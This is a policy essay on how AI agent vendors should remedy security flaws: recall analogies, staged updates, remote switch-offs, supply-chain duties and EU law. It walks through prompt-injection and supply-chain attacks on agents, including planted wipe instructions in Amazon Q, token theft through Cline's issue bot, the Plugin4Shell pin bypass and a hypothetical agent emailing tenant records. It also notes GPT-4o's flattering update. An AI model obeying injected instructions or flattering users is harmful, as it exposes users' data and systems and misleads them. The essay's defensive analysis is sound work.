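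A repair's effectiveness is harder to state when attackers can try again. Suppose an injection attack works 10% of the time and a mitigation stops 60% of the successes, leaving a 4% success rate. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one break-in falls from 99.5% to 87%. A mitigation that is 60% effective per attempt therefore reduces this attacker's chance of breaking in by only about 13%. Attackers may also change their methods, so a vendor should repeat its test with new attacks some months after the repair.

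### Whether agents should have recalls

Calling an agent fix a recall has some clear advantages. Outsiders could learn from a filing like Waymo's what was wrong with a hosted agent, which versions had the fault and when the vendor considered it fixed. A regulator could then reopen the matter if attacks continued. Carmakers don't always volunteer this information. In 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had sent out an Autopilot update without filing a recall, according to another Teslarati article.

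Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for a remote update. Many people associate the word with returning a product to the factory, so customers might stop using an agent that already has the fix. Vendors that fear headlines about a recall may describe a security repair as a routine improvement, or delay it until they have settled on a harmless description. If every small repair were called a recall, customers would soon ignore the word. These are good reasons to choose a plainer name, such as "supervised correction", but not to abandon public filings or tests of the remedy.

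A more serious objection is that investigations are slow. The Autopilot investigation took 28 months to produce a recall. NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas in 2022 and closed it in July 2026 because it had found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). An agent vendor may replace its model several times in four years, so a regulator working at that pace would often rule on a product that no longer exists. The school-bus case went faster because Waymo found the cause and wrote the fix itself. A recall system for agents would have to rely on vendors' own filings in most cases and keep formal investigations for vendors that refuse to file.

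Agents also lack a performance standard. Of the 997 recalls in 2025, 270 were for products that broke a specific federal safety standard. In such cases, the regulator can measure the product against the standard without arguing about what counts as an unreasonable risk. No comparable standard limits how often an agent may obey a stranger's instructions, so a regulator would have to prove a defect each time. Even a narrow standard would help, such as one requiring every approval prompt to name the file that the agent will change.

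Until such standards exist, regulators could judge a remedy against the vendor's own prediction. NHTSA waited until the Autopilot remedy was in almost every car before asking Tesla how many crashes it expected the remedy to prevent. An agent vendor could give its figure when it files, for example that fewer than 2% of attackers will succeed within 15 attempts after the fix. If an independent tester later found that 10% did, the regulator could require a better remedy without first deciding what level of risk is acceptable for all agents. A vendor could protect itself by predicting only a small improvement, but its customers would also see that prediction.

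## Forced updates, switch-offs and the end of support

An agent vendor can usually remedy a flaw in more than one way. The vendor chooses the method, but customers bear much of the burden, so a duty to remedy has to cover how the vendor remedies the flaw as well as whether it does.

### Five remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | How it takes effect | Cost to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
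| Replace the installed software | Machine by machine, as copies update | Possible breakage; pinned copies stay exposed | A new release of Claude Code |
| Change the hosted model | On the vendor's servers, for everyone who uses that model | The agent may behave differently without warning | OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 |
| Add a filter | Usually on the vendor's servers | The agent ignores or refuses some harmless content | Anthropic's scanning of tool results |
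| Disable one tool or connector | Through the server or a setting | One function disappears | Anthropic's block on following links inside fetched pages |
| Suspend the product | The vendor stops answering requests | All work stops, perhaps halfway through a task | The consumer version of Google's Gemini CLI, June 2026 |

Filtering disrupts users more than it appears to, because attacks are so rare that most of the text that even an accurate filter blocks is harmless. At the rate Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, a filter that wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless items would block about 3,300 of them for each attack. Disabling a tool is cruder, but the user can at least see what is missing.

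Suspending an agent can itself cause damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records duplicated and others missing. Unless an attacker is already using the agent, the vendor should refuse new tasks and let running ones reach a safe stopping point before suspending it.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) gives another example of damage that can outlast a repair. Some malware adds a command to Claude Code's settings that runs whenever a session starts and can remain after the developer deletes the package that carried the malware.

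### Evidence that automatic updates work

*Why Silent Updates Boost Web Browser Security* (Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei, 2009) used Google's server logs to see which browser versions people were running. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the newest version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome installed updates silently, Firefox asked first, and Opera's users had to download and install the program again. Chrome users may have been keener on new software than most, but that is unlikely to explain the 73-percentage-point gap between Chrome and Opera.

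*The Attack of the Clones*, a larger study by Antonio Nappa and colleagues (2015), had similar results. It followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs on 8.4 million computers and found that programs that updated automatically were patched significantly faster. Speed mattered because the median share of vulnerable machines with the patch was at most 14% when exploits appeared.

Owners now have even less time to act. Pixee (2026), a company that sells tools for securing code, describes how a researcher at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress sites without logging in. The search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. WordPress released emergency fixes on 17 July 2026 and forced automatic updates on what Searchlight estimates to be more than 500 million sites. The security firm watchTowr reproduced one of the flaws within minutes of disclosure,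 before most site owners could have read an advisory.

Even automatic updates miss some machines. In January 2017 WordPress fixed another serious flaw and kept it secret for six days while the update spread. After WordPress disclosed it, attackers defaced more than 1.5 million pages on sites still running the old version.

### When the update does the damage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software, which runs in the Windows kernel. A new detection rule used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and technicians had to repair them one by one.

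CrowdStrike already let customers stay one or two versions behind, but that option applied only to the program. Configuration files went to everyone at once, so computers running older versions crashed too. The same problem could occur with agents, because a vendor can change the model or a server-side filter without changing the version number on the customer's machine.

An attacker who gains control of an update channel can do worse. In 2020 hackers hid a back door in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In July 2025 an outsider used the same method against an AI agent, getting a change into the public code of Amazon Q's extension for the editor VS Code, which Amazon shipped in version 1.84.0. The change contained instructions for the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The extension had more than 900,000 installations.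 Amazon said a syntax error kept the instructions from running, and it replaced the version within days.

Cline, another coding agent, had a similar failure on 17 February 2026. Someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool, which installed a different agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The version was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline used an AI agent to sort its GitHub issues, and eight days earlier the researcher Adnan Khan had described how an outsider could steal Cline's publishing tokens by putting instructions to that agent in an issue's title. Prompt injection in the issue-sorting agent thus gave access to the coding agent's update channel.

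Customers who had pinned an earlier version of either product didn't receive the faulty one. The evidence therefore supports automatic updates for most users most of the time, and keeping some machines on a slightly older version.

### Updates that change how an agent behaves

An update to an AI agent can change how it decides what to do. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same programming tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The code itself had not necessarily become worse, because the June version often wrapped it in formatting marks that a reader would hardly notice but that broke any program running the answer unchanged.

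In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed poor decisions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its standard tests looked good and that users in a trial seemed to like the version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and went ahead. It changed the model's instructions on 27 April as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

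OpenAI could return to the old version because it was safer. When an update contains a security fix, undoing the update also restores the flaw. Vendors make this worse when they combine fixes with other changes. GitHub released at least 13 builds of Copilot's command-line tool between 25 and 28 November 2026, most of them pre-releases, according to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes*. One build fixed a flaw in which approving an outside tool server could also approve shell commands if the server's name matched one of Copilot's built-in permission types. The same build restored ordinary Git operations, such as saving changes, that had stopped working in some sandboxed folders. Security limits can evidently break normal work, and a customer who skipped the build for fear of new breakage would also have missed the approval fix.

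Google handled a critical flaw in its Gemini CLI better in this respect in April 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI CI RCE* (2026) lists separate fixed versions for the stable and preview releases. Customers on the stable version could get the fix without adopting the preview's new features.

### Pinned versions and staged release

Pinning gives a customer such as a bank time to test each new version. It also helps keep out tampered releases, because people often discover the tampering before the customer updates. William Woodruff (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, examined ten attacks through software packages and found that eight were discovered in less than a week. Anyone who waited a week before installing new versions would have avoided those eight. Security companies scan new packages without installing them for real work, so some bad versions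 would still be found even if every customer waited.

Developers using OpenAI's or Anthropic's API can pin a dated version of a model, but the companies eventually retire it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. Pinning lets customers delay the change, but they must still test the replacement before the deadline.

Staged release is a compromise in which the vendor sends an update to a small group first and to everyone else if nothing goes wrong. The wait leaves most customers exposed to the flaw for longer. Suppose there is a probability q that an update is badly broken, that a broken copy costs its owner B and a compromised copy costs C, and that attackers compromise a share r of the remaining copies each day. If the early group reveals any fault, holding the update back for d days is worthwhile when

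q × B > r × d × C.

If one update in 200 is badly broken, q is 0.5%. The break-even points are then:

| Share compromised per day | Wait | Waiting pays if a broken copy costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 day | 0.2 times a compromised copy |
| 2% | 1 day | 4 times a compromised copy |
| 2% | 2 hours | 0.33 times a compromised copy |

Waiting a day is hard to justify during a fast attack, but waiting two hours usually makes sense. Two hours would have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed machines almost immediately. Sending it first to 1% of the affected computers would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The problem with GPT-4o would probably have taken longer to catch, because people needed days of conversation to agree that something was wrong. Vendors should therefore release emergency fixes to the harness over hours and changes to a model's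 general behaviour over days or weeks.

After the staged release, business customers could have a right to defer the update for a limited time. Microsoft gave home users of Windows a similar right in 2019, when it let them pause updates for up to 35 days. For agents, two weeks might be reasonable for an ordinary flaw and three days for one that attackers are using. Customers who defer should have to switch off the affected tool, if possible, until they update. A bank, for example, would keep the version it had tested but lose the agent's web access until it had checked the new one. This only works if the vendor discloses which tool is affected.

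### Plugin4Shell

Four vendors responded differently to the same flaw, Plugin4Shell. It concerns plugins, add-ons that give an agent new tools or instructions and that agents install from catalogues called marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit, a saved snapshot of the code with a unique 40-character identifier, to stop the plugin's owner from changing the code after somebody has reviewed it. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

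*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes how a plugin's owner could bypass the pin in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and the Gemini CLI. The attack exploits Git, the program that stores the snapshots. The attacker creates a branch (a named line of development) with the pinned identifier as its name, puts malicious code in it and makes it the repository's default. When the agent requests the identifier, Git finds both a branch and a snapshot that match, and it uses the branch. The agent installs the attacker's code but reports that it has installed the reviewed version. The Gemini CLI fetched the right snapshot but then looked it up under the temporary name FETCH_HEAD, so there the attacker only had to give the default branch that name.

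The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, which is a modest barrier because a maintainer can turn hostile, lose a password or hand the project to somebody else. AIR had earlier reported the hijacking of 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, through the repositories behind them.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that a developer installed months ago without the developer clicking on anything. Trent advises turning off automatic updates where the agent's checks are incomplete. That advice should apply only to plugins, because a developer who turned off updates to Claude Code itself would not receive the version that checks plugins properly.

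*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that, to fix the flaw, the agent only has to check the code it received against the pin and stop if they differ. Marketplaces can't make this check for the agent. AIR notes that they could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like identifiers, but this would exclude other hosts that the agents support and would not help with the Gemini CLI. AIR has an interest in making the flaw sound alarming, because it sells its own marketplace and advertises that its customers were safe. However, OpenAI's public repair supports the central finding.

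AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Most of the details below come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Vendor | Response | What customers could read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fixed in Claude Code 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Nine release notes, none about the fix |
| OpenAI | Fixed in Codex 0.146.0; AIR verified it on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
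| Microsoft (GitHub Copilot) | No fix by 21 September | Documentation describing pinned plugins as immune to branch changes |
| Google | Told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch the Gemini CLI | No advisory |

No vendor had published an advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentioned scrolling, dropped connections and plugin loading speed, which gave companies that use such notes to decide which updates are urgent no reason to hurry. OpenAI's clearer note was public at least 36 days before AIR's report and, like the first HTTP/2 fixes, could have led attackers to the same flaw in other products. Nappa and colleagues found that when two programs shared vulnerable code, their patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days. Vendors that share a flaw need to agree on a release date, which is hard when one of them doesn't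 plan to release anything.

It remains unclear whether Microsoft has fixed the missing check in Copilot. Digital Matters found no changelog entry about it, and Trent's account of 26 October covers only the situation at disclosure. Releasebot's notes for 25 to 28 November include no mention of a fix either, though GitHub could have shipped one in October or, like Anthropic, without announcing it. GitHub was also still developing the pinning feature after AIR's warning. *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*, a list of changes in a pre-release that seems to date from July, lists pinning to an exact commit as new. Customers who relied on the documentation in September could not tell whether the pin worked.

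### What a vendor owes after support ends

Google refused to patch because it was retiring the Gemini CLI. It had already stopped serving individual users on 18 June, as Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms, and directed them to its newer Antigravity products. The decision is defensible for those users, because an agent that can't reach its model is of little use, which gave them a reason to remove it.

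Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that Google promised in May to keep supporting the Gemini CLI for organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences, including new models and "other updates". People with paid access keys could also keep using it. Unless Google has since given these customers a fix privately, it declined to make a very small security repair to a product it was still providing to paying customers. Google could have made the repair, since it had fixed the critical flaw in the same program in April.

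Google Cloud's terms of service set a minimum period for keeping deprecated features available, which protects customers from sudden loss. But if flaws aren't fixed during that period, customers can be left with a working agent with a known vulnerability. Moving to the replacement may not solve the problem completely either, since Google had also declined to patch two flaws in Antigravity that it accepted as valid.

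Vendors sometimes repair software after support has ended. In May 2017, three years after ending general support for Windows XP, Microsoft released an XP patch to everyone as the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows. It had already prepared the patch for customers who paid for extended support, so releasing it to everyone else took little extra work. The same would be true for any vendor that still maintains a product for some of its customers.

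Most older programs can run without their maker, but most agents need the vendor's servers, so the vendor can see that people still use an old agent and can end that use. It would therefore be fair to require vendors to repair serious flaws for as long as their servers accept requests from the product, even if they call it deprecated or its declared support period has ended. The likely objection is that vendors would switch old products off sooner to avoid the expense. A minimum notice period would limit this. Individual users of the Gemini CLI had about a month's notice, which is short for someone whose daily work depends on an agent.

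Once the vendor shuts down its servers, it should have far fewer obligations. It should still publish a final advisory listing the serious flaws it knows about and will not fix, because some people will adapt the program to use another company's model or an open-weight model on their own machine. The vendor should also let others repair the code. The Gemini CLI is open source, so once a competent customer learned of the missing check, they could have added it in an afternoon.

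### Remote disabling

Vendors already switch agents off for commercial reasons. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of gh-copilot CLI extension* announced that an older Copilot tool would stop working on 25 October 2025, and Google did the same to individual users of the Gemini CLI. Vendors could use the same power to stop an attack, though neither company presented its switch-off as an emergency security measure.

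In the best-known safety case, Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 because its battery could catch fire. By December, owners in the United States had returned about 93% of the phones, and Samsung announced an update that would stop the rest from charging. The carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute the update, arguing that some customers had no other phone and might need to call for help, but it agreed in January. Verizon's objection was reasonable, but the update was reasonable too, because a burning phone endangers other people as well as the owner who chose to keep it.

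Danger to other people is a good test for agents too. If an owner understands the risk and only the owner's files are exposed, the vendor should warn, offer a fix and generally leave the decision to the owner. If attackers are using hijacked agents to send malicious mail or break into other companies, the owner's willingness to accept the risk isn't enough reason to leave the decision to them. Many cases fall between these two, because a firm's agent may hold data about clients who have no say in the decision.

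The vendor should also disable as little as possible. For Plugin4Shell, GitHub could have blocked plugin installations and updates until a fix was ready, if Copilot lets GitHub control them remotely. Developers couldn't have added plugins for a while, but they could have kept working with the ones they had already checked. Suspending Copilot altogether would have stopped a great deal of harmless work just to close one route of attack.

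A switch of this kind is dangerous if the wrong people control it, as the Amazon Q and Cline cases suggest. An attacker could stop thousands of businesses at once, and a vendor could use a minor flaw as an excuse to push customers onto a more expensive product. At least two people at the vendor should have to approve its use. The vendor should also have to tell customers and a regulator the reason immediately, and restore the function when a fix is available. Hospitals and emergency services should be able to arrange exemptions in advance if they isolate the agent from outside content while the exemption lasts.

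## Which company in the supply chain owes the duty

An agent vendor can update, restrict or switch off only the parts it controls, and others often supply the rest. The supply chain includes the model developer, the harness maker, connector developers, the marketplaces that list connectors, the deployer and the user. Connectors, usually MCP servers, link the agent to files, mail or databases. One company may fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, but a law still has to specify who must act when the flaw is in another party's part or in how the parts combine.

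### Three ways to place the duty

The law could place the duty on whoever introduced the flaw. This seems fair and gives every author a reason to be careful, but nobody would have to act until someone had established who introduced it.

The law could place the duty on the company that can fix the flaw most cheaply, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accident law in 1970. This keeps the total cost of repairs low, though the duty may fall on a company that did nothing wrong. The companies will also disagree about the costs, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

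Under vehicle law, the company that sold the finished product is mostly responsible. Takata made the exploding airbags, but carmakers had to write to owners and replace the airbags. Takata also had to report the defect, because American rules require reports from both the supplier and each carmaker when several makes contain the same faulty part. If an owner buys a part separately and fits it later, the part's maker is responsible, not the carmaker.

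### One hijacked agent

Suppose a letting agency buys an AI agent to arrange repairs and adds a file connector from a marketplace. An employee asks the AI agent to find a plumber. The agent reads a hidden instruction on a review site to email the agency's tenant records to an outside address, and the model follows it. The connector should open only the repairs folder, but it doesn't check requests against that limit, so it fetches the tenants' bank details from another folder. The agency had given the connector access to the whole file store and had let the agent send email without approval.

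| Party | What it knew beforehand | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Review site | Probably nothing | Delete the text |
| Model developer | How often similar attacks succeed in its own tests | Train a more resistant model; scan incoming text |
| Harness maker, which sold the agent | Its own default settings, and any test results the developer shared | Ask before emailing a new address; block the connector |
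| Connector author | Nothing, though a short test would have revealed the missing check | Add the check and release a new version |
| Marketplace | Only the connector's description | Test connectors before listing them; remove this one |
| Letting agency | What the store contained and how much the key opened | Cancel the key, issue a narrower one and warn tenants |
| Employee | Nothing | Report anything odd |

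A more resistant model, a proper folder check, a narrower key or an approval prompt would each have stopped this theft, so no single party caused it. The connector's author made the clearest mistake, but may be a student with no way of contacting the people who downloaded the connector. Even if that mistake were fixed, the agent could still email out anything in the repairs folder.

The cheapest repair depends on how many other connectors have the same fault. Suppose the connector's author can add the missing check for $300, whereas 400 customers would each spend $100 on narrower keys, or $40,000 in all. If no other connector has the fault, the author's repair is the cheapest. But for $20,000, the harness maker could make the agent ask before emailing a new address, which would also stop thefts through other connectors. That costs less than repairing the connectors one by one if at least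 67 have the fault, though probably nobody will know the number on the day of the attack.

The seller, here the harness maker, is much easier to identify. It has the agency's contact details, can send an update and may be able to block the connector remotely. But it didn't supply the connector, which resembles a part that a car owner fitted later. If sellers had to answer for every outside connector, they might ban them all, and customers would have less choice.

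A reasonable compromise would make the seller remedy flaws in whatever it ships, preinstalls or lists in its own marketplace. For other connectors, it would only have to warn customers and block any connector it knows to be dangerous. The connector's author would have to tell sellers about the flaw, and the agency would have to cancel the key and warn its tenants, whom nobody else can identify. The seller could later recover its costs from suppliers under its contracts with them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also puts most duties on the product's manufacturer.

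Placing the whole duty on the model developer would work badly. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook those that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. A developer that tested only its model would not have found the missing folder check.

### Bugs in MCP servers

Many connectors accept inputs that their own descriptions imply they should refuse. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 open-source MCP servers and confirmed 253 bugs, which affected 343 tools on 118 of the servers (43%). The researchers' program works out from a tool's description which inputs the tool should refuse. A language model picks relevant checks from a fixed set and suggests hostile inputs, then ordinary software tries thousands of variations and records what the tool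 does. One tool was described as taking a screenshot of a webpage, and only the word "webpage" indicated that it should refuse other files. When the researchers gave it the address of a system file on the server's own disk, it returned a picture of the file.

Most of the bugs were probably less serious. In 115 cases, a tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58 an attacker could forge entries in a log. Another 64 let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and three let an attacker run system commands. The researchers could test only servers that worked without a login to an outside service. This excluded many connectors to business accounts, so the 43% figure may not apply to them.

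The study also shows how each party leaves safety checks to the others. Ananto and colleagues conclude that many tools rely on the model to pass on only safe inputs, even though an attacker can influence the model. In six harness frameworks, they could trigger a tool by getting the model to repeat text they had written. They reported the missing check to the maintainers of one framework, LangGraph. The tool's author, the harness maker and the model developer could each blame the other two if the law held the party that introduced the flaw responsible.

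Marketplaces could catch many of these bugs before listing a tool. One minute of testing per tool was enough to find 231 of the 253 bugs, so testing 1,500 tools one after another would take about 25 hours. A marketplace would also need staff to review the results, because the researchers had to remove 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates by hand from 508 candidate reports.

Far fewer flaws are public. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the National Vulnerability Database and 100 GitHub projects and found 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. The two studies covered different servers, so the gap between 53 and 253 is only a rough indication of how many flaws are unpublished.

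Harness makers also have to protect customers from hostile connectors, not just careless ones. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) describes a flaw that a malicious server could exploit when a developer began signing in to it. OpenCode has patched it. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that Docker, which makes isolated environments for running agents, fixed a similar flaw. A malicious update to a third-party add-on that the user had already approved could send access keys to an attacker. In both cases the attack would have come from an outsider, but only the maker of the surrounding product could fix the flaw for everyone.

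### The dispute over MCP's defaults

An MCP product can start a connector on the same machine by running a command stored in its settings. If an outsider can change those settings, the product may run any command the outsider chooses. In spring 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traced this danger to Anthropic's official software kits for building MCP products. OX Security had run commands on six live platforms this way and sent more than 30 reports to individual projects. It listed ten affected products, only three of which had a patch.

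OX Security wanted Anthropic to make the kits run only approved or pre-declared commands. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and leaving it to developers to check what reaches the settings. The Model Context Protocol project gives a fuller explanation in its security policy, which states that a malicious connector can already run any code because the user has started it as a program, and that the kit was never meant to isolate it. Deployers who want isolation have to provide it themselves. Other companies gave similar answers, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Cursor replied that users must accept any change to the settings file, and Google called the behaviour a known issue that it had no near-term plan to fix.

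The maintainers are right that a function for starting programs has to start programs. A list of approved commands would offer less protection than it seems to, because common launchers on such a list can run almost any package. Upsonic, one of the ten products OX listed, approved commands this way, and the researchers bypassed the restriction through the launcher npx. Running only commands declared in advance looks stronger, provided an outsider can't also edit the declaration.

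OX's best argument is that each of the hundreds of projects built on the kits has to write the same check, and at least ten failed to do so properly. One safer default would probably take less work than hundreds of separate repairs, even if some existing connectors stopped working. OX sells protection against this problem, and its figure of 200,000 vulnerable installations is an upper estimate, but its case for a safer default doesn't depend on that number.

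The seller rule does not identify a responsible company for MCP itself, which is free and has no buyers. Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) counts only about 21.5% of MCP's clauses as absolute requirements, and the US National Security Agency notes in its guidance that developers can choose whether to tie a session to an identity. A product can therefore follow the standard and still be unsafe. The companies that sell MCP products should have to fix them, and the maintainers of the kits should at least have to warn developers about dangerous defaults. Anthropic partly did this after OX's report by adding advice to use such connectors with caution.

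If someone reports a flaw in one of MCP's official software development kits and it counts as a vulnerability under MCP's policy, that kit's maintainers check with the other kits' maintainers and try to release all the fixes together.

### Flaws that carry over between models

Two models can have the same flaw without sharing any code. Ruth Appel, a researcher interviewed for Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), explains that flaws often carry over between systems with similar training data or designs. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to write nearly nonsensical strings of text that made those models break their rules. The strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though very rarely on Claude 2. More recently, Dziemian and colleagues found attacks on agents that worked across several model families.

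When several vendors' products share a flaw, one vendor's disclosure can endanger another's customers. Suppose five vendors need 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 days to fix it. If each publishes when its fix is ready, attackers can read the first advisory 55 days before the slowest vendor's customers are safe. If everyone waits for the slowest vendor, the fastest vendor's customers get no explanation until 55 days after their fix is ready. A coordinator could set a common date, such as day 30, and prepare a workaround for customers still without a fix. Vendors of hosted agents could apply their fixes immediately and explain them on the common date, because outsiders can't read the code on their servers.

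Software security has a routine for flaws that affect several vendors. CERT/CC runs VINCE, an online platform where the finder and the affected vendors can discuss a flaw in private and agree on a disclosure date. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes guidelines for these cases. In July 2008, the main makers of DNS software, which turns website names into network addresses, released fixes on the same day for a flaw that Dan Kaminsky had found. The details leaked about two weeks later, earlier than Kaminsky had planned, but customers could already install the fixes.

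Disclosure is harder to coordinate for AI models because a vendor can't check for a flaw by reading the model's code. Someone has to run the attack against each model, often hundreds of times. Longpre and colleagues want each developer to run a disclosure programme that can handle flaws shared by many models. They have also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which Stanford HAI describes as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. The center would also standardise communication between companies.

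In April 2025 the researchers were discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. They have since built the FLARE-AI reporting form, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future work any flaws that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), shared data or dependence on another company's model. A centre would be most useful if it tested each reported attack on the leading models and told every developer whose model failed. Its records would attract thieves as much as a regulator's would, so it should delete working attacks once the developers have them. It would also need some legal backing, because developers could otherwise ignore its messages.

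### Volunteer projects such as OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, where it can run commands and send messages through services such as WhatsApp. Its maintainers publish far more about flaws than most companies do. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 advisories from 31 January to 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Most concern ordinary code that programmers can fix. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covers the first 470, of which only 11 concern the text that the model reads, compared with 121 for the program's network gateway.

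OpenClaw has had little money for security work. An early version of its security policy called the project "a labor of love" with no budget for paying researchers. Yet its website sets a target of seven days for fixing critical flaws and 30 days for serious ones. The website also promises that "nothing is out of scope", but a copy of the security policy excludes prompt injection unless the attack gets past a permission check or sandbox. A duty to state clearly which flaws the project will fix would place almost no burden on volunteers and would help users more than an ambitious deadline.

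A legal deadline for repairs would be much harder on volunteer maintainers. AI tools produce so many reports that OpenClaw gives low priority to any that lack a proposed fix. More may come, since *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed AI-generated reports to projects that opt in. Volunteers who faced fines could quit, leaving users with the same code and nobody to repair it.

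Outside help is a better way to get fixes. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw through an OpenAI programme. The project fixed all those it could act on in both its current release and a long-term one. Companies that sell a hosted OpenClaw or build it into a product should have the full duties of a seller, including writing a fix if the volunteers don't. The same should apply to anyone who sells a product based on the Model Context Protocol project's sample servers, which the project offers as teaching examples, not finished software.

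Even when maintainers fix a vulnerability quickly, many copies remain exposed. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, more than 15,000 of which attackers could take over by known methods. The maintainers can't contact owners they don't know, but hosting companies can often find them. Maintainers can also withdraw a dangerous release quickly. In the Cline case, each hour of faster withdrawal would have prevented roughly 500 downloads of the tampered version.

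### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't recall the copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted it on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

| Duty | Volunteer open-source agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
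| Warn the public | Yes, in an advisory and a message inside the program | Yes, on the download page and in a form that software can read |
| Publish a corrected release | Yes, but without a fixed deadline for unpaid maintainers | Yes, if the developer is a company and a useful correction exists |
| Withdraw downloads | Yes, for tampered or very dangerous versions | Only for severe faults, such as a hidden back door |
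| Notify each user | No, unless the project has accounts | No, except for customers the developer knows |
| Force updates or disable copies | No | Impossible for copies on other people's machines |

Withdrawing a model stops new downloads from the official page and may alert companies whose systems fetch the model automatically. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the model contains a back door that makes an agent send files to an attacker. It makes little sense for ordinary prompt injection, because users would probably switch to another model with the same weakness. Researchers should still be able to get a withdrawn model on request to study the fault and test whether derived models have it.

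Derived models are the main obstacle to distributing a correction. Suppose agents use 10,000 copies of the original model and 40,000 copies of fine-tuned versions. If 60% of the original copies are replaced with the corrected model but only 10% of the fine-tuned copies are, the correction reaches 10,000 of the 50,000 copies, or 20%. If the people who made the fine-tuned versions rebuilt them from the corrected model and 60% of those copies were replaced too, it would reach 30,000. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model should therefore name the original and pass on its warnings. A company that sells an agent built on either version can also filter inputs, remove tools or replace the model.

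## What current law requires of agent vendors

Neither the European Union nor the United States yet requires an agent vendor to publish every serious flaw it knows about. The closest law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which puts most duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets a product under its own name. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to repair vulnerabilities. Most other laws that might apply to agents concern incidents, so they usually require nothing until something has gone wrong.

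### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to ENISA and to one country's response team. It reports in stages:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The product and the EU countries where it is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack; what the manufacturer has done and what users can do |
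| Final report | For a vulnerability, 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available; for an incident, one month after the notification | Severity, impact, and details of the remedy |

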